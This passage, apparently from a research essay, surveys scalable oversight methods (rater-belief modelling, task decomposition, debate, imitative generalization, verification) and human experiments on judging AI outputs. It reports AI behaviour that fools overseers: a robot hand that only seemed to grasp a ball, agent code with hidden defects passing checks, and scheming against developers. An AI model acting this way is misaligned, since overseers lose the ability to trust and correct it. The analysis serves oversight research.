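Direct comparisons between AI stand-ins and people give mixed results. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 and people to judge what an explanation implied, and GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (.49 and .50 on general-knowledge questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Hong and Roth asked for a guess at the model's answer, which is closer to what an overseer has to do, and AI judges matched people only about 60% of the time. The mismatch was worst on the questions with changed conditions. Without explanations,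 people were right on 36% of these, while GPT-4.1 was right on about 83% of those it chose to answer, so its score would have been a very misleading estimate of people's accuracy.

Language models that stand in for people may also not share people's limits. Suppose that, according to an explanation, a late payment matters only for large loans to applicants with high debt and no guarantor. A language model might easily apply this to a new applicant, while a reviewer who tries to picture how all four facts interact is near the limit that Halford and colleagues found. The reviewer could check the conditions one at a time, but only with the explanation at hand. In the studies of stand-ins, the predictor always had the explanation available, whereas a real reviewer may have read it a week earlier, along with fifty others.

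A stand-in's gain is therefore a poor estimate of a person's, and a lack of gain is also hard to interpret if the stand-in could already solve the task. Stand-ins are still useful for narrowing a long list of explanations before testing the best ones on people. Those tests should include explanations that describe interactions, and some predictions made from memory, because a stand-in's score is most likely to overestimate a person's in those cases.

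## What do scalable oversight designs ask people to learn or simulate?

In scalable oversight designs, people do tasks such as scoring an answer or deciding who won an argument, and rarely have to predict a model's next output. These tasks still draw on the abilities that the experiments measured, even though they sound easier than prediction. For example, a person who scores a loan decision has to combine several facts, and a person who decides whether to trust a model in a new market has to extrapolate.

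### Rating outputs

The most common design is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score a model's outputs or choose between two of them, without having to predict what the model will do. An algorithm infers from these judgments what people value, and training then pushes the model towards outputs that people will probably value highly.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) points out that a score reflects what the rater believes the model did, although the usual algorithm treats it as a judgment of what the model actually did. In an early experiment the paper cites, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it, and people rewarded it.

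Lang and Forré propose modelling the rater's beliefs. They describe behaviour by its features, such as "the ball is in the hand", and assume that a rater who sees o gives the score

G(o) = Σ ε(o, k) × R(k)

where ε(o, k) is how strongly the rater believes feature k is present, R(k) is how much the rater likes it, and the sum runs over all features. If the designers know ε, they may be able to work out R and apply it to what really happened. In the robot example, they would conclude that the rater likes grasping, not hovering in front of the ball.

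More than one set of values may fit a rater's scores. Suppose a model writes letters to loan applicants, and a rater believes that every polite letter is also accurate. We can infer from the scores only the sum of the values the rater places on politeness and accuracy. If the sum is 10, a polite but false letter could be worth anything from 0 (if the rater cares only about accuracy) to 10 (if the rater cares only about politeness). Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough to span, in the linear algebra sense, all the feature combinations that can occur.

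This design moves the simulation task from the rater to the designer, who has to predict what the rater will believe about each output. The formula is an additive rule, but it can represent interactions if a combination such as "polite and accurate" counts as its own feature. Someone has to think of including that feature, though, and Lang and Forré accept that nobody has a full list of the features a person cares about. They suggest using large AI models to approximate such a list. Their work is theoretical and includes no experiments on people.

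### Splitting a decision into small questions

In task decomposition, people answer small questions about a problem too large to judge as a whole, and a procedure combines their answers. People can relate only three or four inputs at once but can follow a longer rule step by step, so decomposition seems to suit them well, although how well it works depends on the rule.

Suppose a bank's decision depends on six yes-or-no facts. It approves applicants who have

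- a steady job or a guarantor, and
- low debt or a large deposit, and
- a long credit history or a reference from another lender.

A reviewer can answer one question about each pair of facts, and then check whether all three answers are "yes". No step involves more than three facts or answers. Splitting the rule this way still gives the right answer because once the reviewer knows that an applicant has a job or a guarantor, it doesn't matter which.

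Two yes-or-no facts have four combinations. A single yes-or-no question can replace the two facts only if the combinations fall into at most two groups, where swapping one combination for another in the same group never changes the decision. The rule "approve anyone with at least four of six favourable facts" fails this test because the decision can depend on whether a pair has zero, one or two favourable facts. The reviewer therefore has to pass on a count instead of a "yes" or "no".

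Very few rules about six yes-or-no facts can be split into questions about three fixed pairs. There are 16 possible yes-or-no rules for each pair and 256 for combining the three answers, so these questions can reproduce at most 16³ × 256 = 2²⁰ rules, or about a million, out of 2⁶⁴ possible rules. Rules that people write are probably much more likely to split this way than rules picked at random, but nobody wrote the rule that a trained model follows.

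Some legal rules do split neatly into parts. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed debt cases in which a court could rule against people who had not defended themselves. Each case had to meet seven requirements, and each requirement held only if all its parts did. For example, the complaint had to give the date of the last payment, a sworn declaration had to support that date, and the debt buyer had to have filed within four years of it. The students judged the parts, and the researchers combined their answers.

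Some of the students also saw an AI system's recommendation on each part, with quotations from the case files. They were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others on the average requirement and about a quarter faster. Because both groups answered the same small questions, this result measures the benefit of the AI system, not of splitting the task.

Accuracy is also a poor measure here because most cases were sound. On the last-payment requirement, students were right 78% of the time without the AI system and 88% with it. Someone who accepted every case would have been right 84% of the time but missed all 32 defects in the 204 reviews. The students caught 91% of the defects without the system and 97% with it.

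### When no single part is informative

For some rules, knowing only some of the facts doesn't help a reviewer predict the decision. Suppose a model approves applicants who have an odd number of favourable facts out of six. Mathematicians call this rule parity, and its three-fact version is Type VI, the hardest of the six types that Shepard and colleagues tested. If all combinations of facts are equally common, a reviewer who knows five of them still has only a 50% chance of guessing the decision correctly, so asking about two or three doesn't help on its own.

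The reviewer can still reach the answer in small steps, by going through the facts one at a time and keeping track of whether the number of favourable ones so far is odd or even. Each of the five steps has two inputs, the previous result and the next fact. But any mistake reverses the decision unless another mistake reverses it back. If the reviewer gets each step right 95% of the time and mistakes are independent, the final answer is right in (1 + 0.9⁵)/2, or about 80%, of cases. Mistakes are less likely to change the answer under the earlier rule, because once one condition has failed, mistakes about the other two don't matter.

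In both examples, the questions are easy to answer, but someone had to know the rule to choose them. Decomposition therefore reduces the work of applying a rule more than the work of finding one.

The small questions can also be hard in themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming, or secretly working against its developers. Experts may disagree about this even when it is the only question they are asked. The paper also warns against treating related answers as independent. If four checks each miss a fault 10% of the time, they will all miss it in only one of 10,000 cases if they are independent, but could all miss it in one of ten if they fail on the same cases.

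*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small questions help people check an answer. After about 20 minutes of online research on each question, 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Half of them also got a list of smaller questions to look up, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have been right 75% of the time.

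When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought at least one question on its list would probably lead people in the right direction, but often fewer than half would. Participants still had to recognise which questions mattered. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong.

### Judging one disputed step

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that exposing a false argument is easier than defending one.

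Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge needs to read. One of their protocols works like this:

1. Alice, one of the debaters, writes down the result of every step in a calculation.
2. Bob, the other, either accepts her work or points to one step that doesn't follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge checks only that step.

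In the parity example, Alice would write "odd" or "even" after each of the five steps. If her final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can point to it. The judge then looks at that step's two inputs and its result.

For a calculation with s steps, the judge reads the number of the disputed step and the three values, which take at most log₂ s + 3 bits in total (rounding the logarithm up). With six facts, this is six bits, so the judge could just as well read all six facts. The only benefit in that case is that the judge never has to combine more than two values. But with a million facts, the judge would read only 23 bits.

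People can easily do this, but the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability, so an honest Bob always finds the mistake. It also assumes that everyone agrees on which steps the calculation should contain. The judge learns little about the model, and after confirming one step for one applicant, may have no idea what the model will decide about the next applicant.

### How people do as judges

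Many disputes have no agreed list of steps, so the judge has to read and weigh both sides' arguments. Experiments on people have mostly tested this harder task. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after people read a debate or heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others.

| Experiment | Format | Before | After |
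|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease. The debate and single-adviser formats both had three rounds, and judges could question the AI systems. When the single adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge gave up that answer about half the time.

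*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people in five conditions on little-known scientific and technological topics. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but the judges' initial accuracy was well below 50%, so guessing at random after the debate would have produced more than half of the improvement. The final score corresponds to 53 correct answers out of 92, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The debates seem to have made people doubt their false beliefs, but the results are weaker evidence that people could tell which debater was right.

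When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Language models were unreliable substitutes for human judges, because debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not quite significant.

In these experiments, a judge who always believed the single adviser would be right only about half the time. Real models are usually right more often than that, so an oversight design has to do better than accepting their answers. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned a language model whose initial answers were right 75% of the time. Those who first read arguments for both sides scored 73% and the others scored 69%, so neither group did better than the model alone.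 The arguments did help when the model was wrong, and those cases matter most for oversight.

### Judging a hypothesis

Some answers are impossible to check in time, such as whether an unfamiliar kind of borrower will repay a loan in ten years. Imitative generalization, which Paul Christiano proposed and also called "learning the prior", is meant for such cases. A neural network trained on a million past loans would extrapolate to new borrowers using its own inductive bias, which nobody chose. The proposal is to use people's inductive bias instead:

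1. An AI system searches for a written set of hypotheses, z, about what makes people repay.
2. People judge how plausible z is and use it to predict the outcomes of past loans.
3. The search keeps the z with the highest value of log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z), where xᵢ is a past applicant, yᵢ is the outcome, and both probabilities come from people's judgments.
4. People use this z to predict outcomes for some of the new borrowers, and a model learns to imitate those predictions for the rest.

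Predicting from z resembles applying a rule printed on a card, which people do fairly well if the rule is short, but z might contain thousands of claims. An advantage over asking a model to explain itself is that people's predictions depend on z, so z has to contain information that helps them predict.

Judging its plausibility is a different task, and people's preference for simple rules could do harm there. Data can outweigh that preference, as in Lucas and colleagues' model, and a million past loans should usually be enough.

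However, when two hypotheses fit all the past loans equally well and disagree only about the new borrowers, the preference determines which one is chosen. Imitative generalization is designed for such cases, so it depends on people having sensible expectations about unfamiliar inputs. The experiments on extrapolation give reason to doubt that they always do.

Critics also object that people are bad at assigning probabilities even to simple statements. People also can't rate each claim in z separately and multiply the results, because the claims may interact. A partial answer is that people may only need to judge whether a change makes z more or less plausible. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, discussed with Filan (2021) how imitative generalization could add to debate. Imitative generalization is still closer to a research proposal than to a working method.

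### Is checking enough?

A designer of oversight methods might object that an overseer needs to verify a model's outputs, not simulate them. If a reviewer can tell whether each loan decision is right, it doesn't matter whether they could have predicted it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes learning from human ratings as based on the principle that verifying is easier than generating.

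Thirty-two people took part in tests of this method. On school mathematics questions, they were right 66% of the time when they worked alone, 83% when they compared two other people's solutions, and 91% when they compared two of these comparisons, called critiques. Part of this gain came from using more people's work, since a majority vote among five separate answers was right 82% of the time. On harder questions, people were right 44% of the time alone and 69% when they compared two solutions by an AI model that was itself right 63% of the time. Comparing critiques raised this only to 70%, and adding another level of critique lowered it to 66%, but with 64 questions these last two differences could easily be chance.

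The objection is a good one when somebody will check each decision. It is weaker when there are too many decisions to check, because the overseer then has to choose which ones to check, and choosing well requires predicting where the model will fail.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard this can be. In the study, 36 programmers worked on tasks with an AI coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, but the programmers knew that these covered only basic functions. They could also run the code on any input, though to expose a defect this way they had to think of an input on which it would fail. They fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

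An AI system's own confidence can help with the choice. In Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, an AI system judged whether 1,918 sentences were accurate and was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. Letting people decide the 280 sentences on which it was least confident, by majority vote, raised accuracy to 89.3%. This rose to 91.3% when they also saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. (When they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much.)

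But by these figures, the AI system made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were in sentences that nobody checked. To catch those, an overseer would have to predict when the system is confident and wrong.

Random checks don't require people to predict what a model will do, and they are the strongest support for the objection. They give a good estimate of how often a model is wrong, but finding rare failures takes many checks. If a model fails in one case out of 1,000, a reviewer needs about 3,000 random checks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

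Reviewers also learn little from random checks about inputs unlike those in the sample. If a bank starts lending in another country, its reviewers have to extrapolate from decisions they have verified at home. Carro and colleagues tested something similar in one condition, where people read a debate about one claim and then judged a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carried over, because these people scored about as well as those who judged the debated claim. But the margin of error was roughly nine points, so the result is also consistent with no benefit.

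An overseer can therefore often do without forward simulation of every output, but not without some idea of which inputs the model gets wrong.

None of these experiments varied the class of rule that people had to judge. Worledge and colleagues come closest, because they report results for each legal requirement. The AI system's help improved results by about ten percentage points on the date of the last payment, but made almost no difference on whether the plaintiff had asked for more than the original complaint did. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers fixed 8% of the hidden defects in one task and 75% in another. These tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the rule's form.

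A direct test would keep the same six facts about each applicant and vary only the rule, which would be a points total, the three either-or conditions above, or parity. Participants would judge whether a decision followed the rule. They would do this alone, with the help of small questions, or after two debaters had narrowed the dispute to one step. If this analysis is right, narrowing the dispute should help most with parity, because a single mistake in a long count reverses the answer.
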